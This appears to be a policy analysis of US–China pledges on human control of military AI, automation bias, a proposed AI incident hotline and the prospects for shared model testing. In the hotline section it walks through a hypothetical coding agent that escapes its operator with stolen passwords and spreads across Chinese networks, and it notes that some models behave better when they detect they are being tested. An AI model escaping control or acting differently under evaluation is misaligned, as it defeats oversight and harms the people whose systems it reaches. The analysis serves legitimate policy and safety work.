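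Ruling out "autonomous" action requires more human involvement, at least in American usage. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even when an operator is watching and can stop it. Bessent's sentences are consistent if the two words mean different things. For small actions a person would have to be somewhere in the process, and for major ones a person would have to choose or approve the target. No official in either government has offered this reading, but our officer satisfies it.

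"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the importance of the target or the danger of escalation. These measures often conflict. Shooting down one unmanned aircraft is a small action, but over the Taiwan Strait it could start a crisis. A thousand drones that each destroy a truck might make up a major operation in which no single strike is major. Beijing would probably treat any strike on Chinese soil as major, however small.

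Some threshold is still sensible. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react. A rule that a person must approve every shot would make those guns useless, and neither navy would accept it.

**Control.** Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A commander who reviews the previous night's strikes and changes the settings could meet that standard.

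Campaigners against autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system has to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who use it, and the outcome has to be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. An officer who has five seconds to approve a strike on a building, and doesn't know why the software chose it, probably doesn't understand enough to meet the second condition.

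### What American rules require

American policy has never required a person to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. The current Pentagon directive, from January 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". American diplomats told the UN weapons talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level varies with the weapon, the target and the setting. A person may exercise judgment when deciding to release an autonomous weapon into an area, and leave the choice of target to the machine. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include systems that defend ships and bases under human supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

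The missile in our scenario does not count as autonomous, because an operator selected the target. The directive does not cover the software that proposed the target either, because it governs only weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI as such.

Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to issue an updated directive and required him to review it every year. No new version seems to have been published by early December. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that beneath the rhetoric there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the definitions to make them more precise without replacing them, and notes that "autonomous weapons"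 has no agreed definition.

Military doctrine is changing faster than the directive. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new principles for choosing targets but did not publish them. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that they describe today's systems as ones in which a human starts the action, and foresee ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The principles also state that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems", but warn against over-reliance on AI output. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a phrase as vague as Bessent's "major". The doctrine raises a sharper problem for the Shenzhen understanding than our scenario does, because the Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon includes one that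 starts an attack while a person only watches, and Bessent's wording forbids such an attack if it is major.

The Pentagon is also building an organisation to use such weapons in large numbers. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview, scheduled its first operations for 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command needs authority from Congress, though the memo allows Hegseth to delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. The Senate's defence bill would authorise a similar command, but the House's would not (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Both bills lapse on 3 January if Congress has not passed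 a final version.

Nothing in the memo contradicts the understanding, since people fly many drones by remote control. But the command's mission is to field cheap unmanned weapons at scale, and that works only if one person supervises many of them, with less attention for each.

American rules are firmer on nuclear weapons. In December 2024, a month after the Lima meeting, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The law sets no penalty. It also does not change the president's sole authority to order a launch, so it protects human control over carrying out the order better than human control over the decision to give it. A 2023 bill to forbid spending on nuclear launches by autonomous AI did not pass.

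The United States has since dropped one public safeguard. The framework issued with Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI barred agencies from removing the human from actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum rescinds Biden's "and associated guidance", though the classified annex he ordered may well contain the same ban. In public, the American commitment now rests mainly on the 2024 law and the Lima statement.

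### What China's papers allow

China has published no equivalent of the American directive. It has set out its views in working papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers.

In April 2018 China proposed at the talks that lethal autonomous weapons be defined by at least five features. Such a weapon kills, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, and is one that nobody can stop once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and it learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected. That month, Chinese diplomats said they would support a ban on using such weapons but not on developing them.

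Few commanders would want a weapon that attacks people without regard to who they are and ignores orders to stop, so a ban on it would barely constrain an army. A drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself but has an off switch falls outside the definition because it lacks at least one of the five features.

In a July 2022 paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the five features, and "acceptable" ones, which may have a high degree of autonomy but remain "always under human control". It defined such control as people being able to suspend the weapons at any time and the weapons complying with the laws of war. This definition gives Xi's sentence in Shenzhen some content, though he did not refer to the paper. The officer in our example easily meets it, and so does a swarm that picks its own targets, provided that a person can suspend it at any time and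 it complies with the laws of war.

The requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon could be stricter than it looks. In Ukraine, both armies gave drones the ability to steer themselves during the last part of an attack, because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. Once the link is gone, nobody can suspend the drone. Read literally, China's paper makes such a weapon unacceptable, while the American directive could allow it. Beijing probably doesn't intend to rule out these drones.

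| Commitment | Officer approves the AI's proposal in seconds | AI starts the attack while an officer watches and can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | Not covered; if the weapon is nuclear, allowed by the letter | Not covered; if the weapon is nuclear, forbidden |
| Bessent: humans "involved" | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Bessent: not "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed | Forbidden if the attack is major and the Pentagon's definition applies |
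| Xi: AI "under human control" | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| US directive, 2023 | Allowed | Allowed, usually after senior review |
| China's UN paper, 2022 | Allowed | Allowed while the off switch works |
| "Meaningful human control" | Probably forbidden | Forbidden in most versions |

The laws of war restrain the hurried officer more than any of these promises do. An attacker has to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An officer who had ten minutes and spent only five seconds checking may have broken that duty, though five seconds may have been all that was feasible if an enemy launcher was about to fire.

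China's defence white papers place its nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first also gives it less need for a machine that could fire quickly. But China has no public law corresponding to the American one of 2024, and outsiders cannot read its procedures.

### How the two governments have voted and signed

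In 2019, the United States and China joined the other parties to the weapons convention in adopting eleven guiding principles by consensus. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Bessent's understanding adds little to this beyond the idea of a threshold. The two countries have seldom supported the same text since 2019.

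| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Launched it | Did not join |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| Seoul "blueprint for action" on military AI, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed |
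| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | Against | Appears to have abstained |
| Declaration of the military AI summit at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Under Biden, the United States tried to gather states around voluntary rules that it had written, but under Trump it has turned down most multilateral texts on the subject. China has been more consistent, praising human control in principle but usually staying away when others try to put it into words. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that terms such as "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" were too general and needed clarifying, which was fair, though its own "human control" is no clearer.

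The blueprint that China declined in Seoul contained the longer nuclear formula, with "informing and executing". Two months later, Xi accepted the shorter one in Lima. The first version of the American-led declaration, in February 2023, also contained the longer formula, but the final text that November did not. More than one government has therefore had difficulty with the part about informing a leader's decision.

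### How much is a quick approval worth?

All these promises assume that a person who approves a machine's proposal adds something to the decision. Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence, suggests that a person in a hurry may add very little.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer that warned them of problems and was usually right. When the computer missed a problem, these students noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the instruments. Some also followed the computer's wrong advice when the instruments plainly contradicted it.

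Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 46 percent.

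The experiment closest to our scenario is a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to classify one of the images without its mark and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they changed their judgment about two thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent for first judgments to about 50 percent for final ones.

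If an AI system proposes 100 strikes on the wrong targets, an officer who judges each case for himself, with the 70 percent accuracy of those participants, would stop 70. If he gives way two thirds of the time when the machine disagrees with him, he stops about 23, and the other 77 go ahead even though a human took part in every decision. The participants were not soldiers and the images were hard to read, so the real figures could be much better. They could also be worse, since the officer may have hundreds of proposals to review and a commander pressing him to work faster.

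In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that some had spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender marked as a militant, often only to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants in this way and said its analysts checked each target independently.

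People do not always defer to machines. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Training might therefore help, though a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Changing the procedure may work better, for example by having officers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, or by inserting some false targets to test their attention.

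Such measures slow the approval of targets. One officer can approve 180 targets an hour at 20 seconds each, but only six at ten minutes each. An army that wanted to spend ten minutes on each target without losing pace would need thirty times as many officers, and it would fear that its enemy was not taking the same care.

### Empty words or a useful norm?

Critics can easily make their case from the record. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. A Treasury secretary, who commands no forces, announced it. Before the September summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). At the Shenzhen summit he opposed any regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA.

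The Pentagon has also resisted enforceable limits. Early in 2026 it decided that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). When the AI company Anthropic asked for a contract that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth refused and sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). If the Pentagon did not intend to use AI that way, the clause would have restricted it little, though its officials could reasonably object to a supplier setting military policy.

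A requirement that a human merely be present can also do harm by shifting blame from the people who designed the system and set its pace to an officer who had no real chance to catch the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The argument for the pledge is that norms often begin as vague statements. Obama and Xi's wording on commercial hacking spread to the G20 within two months. The Lima pledge gave later governments a sentence to quote, and an officer in either country who proposed automating a nuclear launch would now have to explain why his leader's public commitment did not apply. Incentives also favor the pledge, because a nuclear power that might gain from being the only one to automate launch is still safer if none of them do. China's Communist Party also insists on commanding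 the army, so it is unlikely to want weapons outside its control.

Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans. He also noted that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and wanted both sides to do this "homework before paying a terrible price". His argument for clear limits is a good one, but the understanding does not set any.

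The Lima promise is the more valuable of the two, even though it covers less, because both governments published it in matching words and it names one decision that everyone can recognise. The Shenzhen understanding will have little force in either country until someone writes it into an order. In Washington, the obvious place is the overdue directive on autonomous weapons, though Congress could also write it into law. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, mentions a bill by Senator Mark Kelly to protect human responsibility in defence systems, but the bill has not passed. In Beijing, a spokesperson could repeat Bessent's sentence, but none has.

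A modest next step would be to extend the Lima commitment so that people also control the steps that inform and execute a nuclear decision. The United States had that policy until at least 2024, and nobody has reported a Chinese plan that it would prevent. Human checks on early warning would delay each side's response by a few minutes at most, but a government that fears a surprise attack may think it needs those minutes.

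## Would a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

A channel for reporting AI incidents would probably help with accidents that neither government wants, if technicians on both sides use it routinely. It would help much less in a confrontation over Taiwan. Beijing did not take urgent American calls after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999, a mid-air collision in 2001 and the shooting down of a Chinese balloon in 2023, for reasons other than faulty equipment.

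### What the two governments have announced

Scott Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. He called it a "notification mechanism" and said relations between the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", according to AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The next day he spoke of "an incident line" and said the two sides still had to define shared protocols for critical threats. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* lists the same threats he had suggested for the Dialogue. They are runaway agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, and do not include an attack by one government on the other.

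Bessent has described the threshold for reporting only roughly. He wanted the two sides to report incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Both governments announced the channel that week, but Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, pointed out that the White House document left open how it would operate, which agencies would run it and what kinds of incident would trigger its use. In October Bessent was still describing the procedure as a proposal that he assumed Beijing would accept, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Neither government has since announced that the line is open.

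### What the negotiators still have to decide

"National security threat" is a poor trigger for reporting because in the first hours nobody knows whether an incident is one. An AI agent loose in a hospital network looks at first like an ordinary break-in. After the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, governments chose a more practical test for nuclear accidents. A state must give notice when radioactive material has crossed its border, or may cross it, in amounts that could endanger another country. The equivalent test for AI would be whether an agent has escaped its operator's control and has reached, or could reach, computers in the other country. Misuse by terrorists or criminals needs a different trigger, since the evidence will usually come from police or spies.

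Companies will normally notice an escaped agent before their governments do, but The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that the proposal leaves them out. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident to the authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. A California law of the same year gave AI developers 15 days for most serious incidents, and 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that an American company has not reported, so it would need to require American companies to report within hours. The first message could be very short, with corrections to follow.

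Openly published models complicate the duty to report. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that anyone can download such a model, change it and run it without the developer's knowledge. Most leading Chinese models are openly published. If a criminal in a third country uses one to attack American banks, Beijing may know no more about the attack than Washington. So the duty to report should fall on whichever government detects the incident first, wherever the model came from.

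A technical agency on each side would be better placed to answer the line than Bessent and He, whose offices don't handle network intrusions. Each agency could keep a duty officer available at all hours, with authority to act on a warning and a quick route to the leadership. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

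The duty officer also has to know that a message is real. AI can now imitate a voice or a face, and an AI agent that has broken into government networks might read or forge messages there. The channel should therefore run on separate equipment and carry written text, with encryption keys exchanged in person. Washington and Moscow exchanged keys this way in 1963, when each government delivered coding tapes through its embassy in the other capital. The coding method was simple and well known, so neither had to reveal its secret ciphers.

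Governments will want to keep much more than their ciphers secret. A full account of an accident could reveal what a laboratory is building, and an account of a terrorist plot could expose an informer. A useful warning can leave most of this out. For example, the other side's defenders need to know which passwords an AI agent has stolen, which network addresses it uses and what stops it, but not how its developer trained it.

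The hardest problem is what the other government may do with a report. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models. A Chinese official considering whether to report an accident at one of them would have to expect Washington to use the report to justify new sanctions. American officials would worry about lawsuits and propaganda. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator does not use those reports to punish them, though it can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere. The two governments could make a similar promise, but each would still have the information the other had reported.

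### A runaway agent, hour by hour

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times. In a similar but hypothetical case, a coding agent that an American company is testing escapes with stolen passwords at 11 p.m. in Washington, which is noon in Beijing. Four hours later it controls 100 machines at a Chinese cloud company, and the number doubles every two hours unless someone stops it. By coincidence, an American aircraft carrier is exercising near Taiwan.

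| Hour | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent escapes and nobody notices | The same |
| 4 | The company's engineers notice and call its lawyers; 100 Chinese machines infected | The engineers notice and call a government duty officer |
| 6 | Cranes stop at a Chinese port; investigators trace the traffic to American servers | Beijing's duty officer receives the stolen passwords, the addresses and a note that this is an accident |
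| 8 | Beijing calls the American embassy, whose staff truthfully know nothing | The cloud company cancels the passwords; the spread stops at 400 machines |
| 12 | 1,600 machines infected; Chinese hackers enter American port networks to prepare a reply, and American defenders detect them | Beijing sends a list of infected machines, and the company finds copies it had missed |
| 24 | 102,400 machines infected; each president is considering how to answer an attack that he thinks the other began | Technicians compare logs, and diplomats argue about compensation |

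The example assumes conditions that favor the channel. The engineers notice within four hours, the company tells its government at once, and the government is willing to admit the mistake. If the engineers had noticed only at hour 20, there would have been nothing to report before then. Defenders would also slow the spread without any help.

Beijing has to believe the message too. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to report a real accident 80 percent of the time, and to send a false reassurance in 40 percent of attacks. A message then lowers their estimate of the probability of an attack only from 50 to 33 percent. But an attacker has little reason to send a message that contains the means to stop the agent, because that would ruin the attack. If an attacker would send such a message in only 4 percent of attacks,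 receiving it lowers their estimate to about 5 percent.

Silence on a working line is also informative. With the original figures, if no message arrives, the probability of an attack rises from 50 to 75 percent. A government that opens a channel and then hesitates to use it may look guiltier than if the channel had never existed.

A reassurance can backfire when the other side cannot check it. In a crisis simulation from the 2010s, described by one of its organisers in War on the Rocks, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to calm Beijing. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit.

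### What routine use added between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline the following June. It carried text by teleprinter rather than voice. Each leader wrote in his own language and the receiving side translated, which gave everyone time to think. Operators tested the line every hour with passages of literature and other harmless text, so that they would find any fault before a crisis.

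Tests of the hotline had not settled who should answer it. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it on the first morning of the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, his message arrived at the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled learning only then that the line ended there. He had it connected to the White House. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the American aircraft heading that way were only going to investigate.

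The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 is a closer model for AI, because it dealt with frequent small accidents. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The agreement required commanders to use agreed signals, keep clear of the other side's formations, and refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them, mostly out of public view. American naval officials credited the agreement with making serious incidents rarer, and the navies kept using it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

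The naval agreement probably lasted because both navies wanted the same thing and because it avoided political questions, such as where either fleet could sail. The officers also came to know one another, so a complaint about a reckless captain went to someone who had handled the last one. An AI channel that carried a few minor reports a month would build the same familiarity. If governments reserved the channel for catastrophes, it would go unused for years, and both sides would have to learn how it worked during the first catastrophe.

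### The US–China record

The United States and China have copied most of these arrangements. In January 1998 their defence ministers signed an agreement on military maritime consultation, the first confidence-building measure between the two armed forces, according to udn. It set up working groups and a yearly meeting of senior officers, but unlike the American–Soviet agreement, it contained no rules for captains and pilots.

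On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island without permission. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally, but for hours he could not reach any of them by phone. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington sent a letter saying that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing. The two sides met under the consultation agreement to discuss the collision that September.

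A defence telephone link followed in 2008. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Washington had used its hotlines to China, they had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". In 2014 the two governments added two memoranda, on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe behaviour when ships and aircraft meet. The behaviour rules worked only when Beijing chose to follow them. Between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft, more than in the previous decade. American commanders reported a sharp drop after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, though the rules had not changed.

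Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry declined, later saying that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

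A call can fail for two reasons. In 2001 Chinese officers probably could not speak until the leadership had decided what to say. An AI channel can largely avoid this by asking only for confirmation of receipt, which a duty officer can send without political approval. In 2023 China refused the call as a deliberate signal, and no procedure can prevent that. But while a defence minister trying to calm a crisis needs a conversation, a warning about an escaped agent can be mostly effective without a reply, as long as someone in Beijing passes on the passwords.

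### Preventing crises or managing them

Americans usually conclude, as they did when China suspended the nuclear talks in 2024, that channels should stay open whatever else happens. Rust describes Washington as wanting guardrails "siloed" from the rest of the relationship, while Beijing would rather prevent crises than manage them. Chinese officers have compared risk-reduction measures to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. In their view, American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating so close to China, and making encounters safer would only encourage more of them. China still objected to "close-in reconnaissance" in its statement after the friendly working group meeting in Hawaii this May, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

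The Chinese argument is strongest where one side's deliberate policy creates the risk, as with surveillance flights. It is weaker for an escaped AI agent, because neither government sent it. Refusing a warning about one would hurt the Chinese port more than the White House. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, similarly told The Straits Times that a notification system would not need strategic trust first, because it starts from vulnerabilities that both countries share. He wants designated contacts, agreed types of incident and emergency procedures.

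A Chinese official could still apply the seat-belt argument to AI. Trump has refused to slow American development, and a channel that makes accidents less frightening might make the race easier to defend. The essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that procedural guardrails will not be enough unless the governments also agree on substantive, reciprocal restraints. That is a good reason to want more than a hotline but not to delay one, since the next escape may come well before any agreement on restraint.

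MacCarthy and Schonander propose a modest arrangement in which technical experts would regularly exchange methods, perhaps with a commitment to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. They think the industry analyst Paul Triolo asks too much when he proposes a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations, model theft and military escalation. Their version is easier to agree on and, because it involves fewer politically contentious issues, easier to keep running during a political dispute. It would do little if one government suspected the other of using AI to attack it.

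### The unsigned military memorandum

The two militaries are negotiating separately about those harder cases. In October 2025 Pete Hegseth and the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. In September 2026 the militaries promised the memorandum on crisis communication, and working-level officials discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls these talks annual, but the group first met in 2020, and China's defence ministry counted the November meeting as only its fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*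 (2026).

Neither government had announced a signing by early December. The delay seems to come from Washington. The South China Morning Post's sources, cited by udn in mid-November, said the Pentagon, White House and State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover, while Beijing appeared to want it finished. A Chinese analyst told the paper that existing arrangements can handle a close encounter between two ships, but not an escalation over Taiwan or a crisis involving nuclear weapons.

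This reverses the usual roles. It may mean that Beijing now values crisis management more than before, or only that it sees a signed text as another American endorsement of the relationship Xi has described. Whether China keeps using the channels after the next large arms sale to Taiwan would show which explanation is right.

Other military contacts have grown in the meantime. While Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, officers from both sides met in Shanghai to review how well pilots and captains had followed the encounter rules, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States sought "strategic stability" with China while insisting on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official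 says* (2026). Hegseth may visit China soon, which would be an obvious occasion to sign the memorandum, but the Chinese defence ministry has not confirmed the trip.

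## Could the two sides agree on testing rules or limits for advanced AI?

Washington and Beijing could probably agree to compare methods for testing AI models and to warn each other about terrorists and criminals who misuse them. They are very unlikely to agree soon to limit how powerful the models become. Trump has refused to slow American development, senior Chinese advisers have also rejected a slowdown, and the two governments disagree about whether American controls on computer chips belong in the talks.

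The table lists the main options, starting with the one that would cost both sides least.

| Possible agreement | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Compare methods for testing models before release | Some know-how about probing models | The same |
| Act together against biological and cyber misuse by non-state groups | Some company secrets and intelligence about attackers | The same, and some freedom to publish models openly |
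| Protect the files that hold trained models | Money and some speed | Open release of its strongest models |
| Ban AI attacks on nuclear command systems | A possible wartime weapon against Chinese command networks | A possible wartime weapon against American ones |
| Cap the compute used to train a model | Most of its lead | Growth beyond the cap |
| Ban superintelligence | The prize it is racing for | The chance to reach it or copy it |

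### Guardrails and brakes

Trump's statements on AI limits seem to conflict. In September he ruled out "putting on brakes", and CBS News quotes his reason as "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Eight weeks later, the day after the Shenzhen summit, he said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would be. In Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, then added, "We have to be careful", according to VOA.

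The statements are consistent if a guardrail is a rule about how people use AI and a brake is a rule about how fast companies improve it. Tracking terrorists or leaving nuclear command systems alone would hardly affect the pace of improvement, but a compute cap would limit it. Bessent made a similar distinction on 20 November when he said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

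A test that every model must pass before release is both a guardrail and a limit, because a company cannot release a model that fails. Bessent has offered only to exchange "best practices", which would leave each government free to ignore a bad result.

### Comparing tests

Before a model is released, testers try to make it do dangerous things. They might check whether beginners get further with a laboratory procedure when the model helps them, or whether the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. An exchange between the two sides would cover how to design such tests, without giving either side access to the other's models.

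Both governments say they want better testing. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for a system to test and evaluate AI risks and for countries to share information about threats. On 14 September 2026 Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the official list of risks. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" against losing control of AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

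The main objection to sharing tests is that a good test for danger reveals some of the knowledge needed to create it. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, and the same techniques help a developer who wants a stronger product. A list of hard questions about pathogens also shows which steps matter most. The two sides could keep the questions secret and share only the procedure, such as how many people to test and what to compare them with. There are precedents for both sharing and withholding safety technology. In 1962 an American official publicly described the electronic locks on US nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy them. In the 1990s Washington turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks.

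Even if the two sides agreed on a testing method, they would also have to make the hardest decision, which is whether to release a model given its results. Suppose beginners complete 25 percent of a dangerous procedure on their own and 40 percent with a model's help. Chinese and American testers might agree on both figures and still disagree about releasing it.

Beijing has some reason to distrust American testers too. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well have been right, but the Commerce Department used them to warn people against using a competitor's product.

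### Terrorists, criminals and open models

Bessent wanted shared protocols on cyber and biological weapons. The American side also planned in September to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, according to a Nikkei report cited in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese account of those talks contained no response to the American proposals.

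Biology is the easier of the two areas to agree on, because neither government gains if an amateur makes a pathogen and both have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans such weapons. An agreement could require developers to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Scientists from the two countries have worked together on biosecurity before, when experts from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped write guidelines for researchers in 2021.

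Cyberattacks are a harder area for agreement because both governments employ hackers. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. A Chinese or American company that shared everything it knew about attackers might expose its own government's operations. Bessent has also said that keeping the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Describing Chinese models this way makes it difficult to invite China to cooperate against hackers.

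Open publication is the other obstacle, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. American chip controls "cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights that are already trained", according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Washington is also poorly placed to demand that China stop, since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports openly published models.

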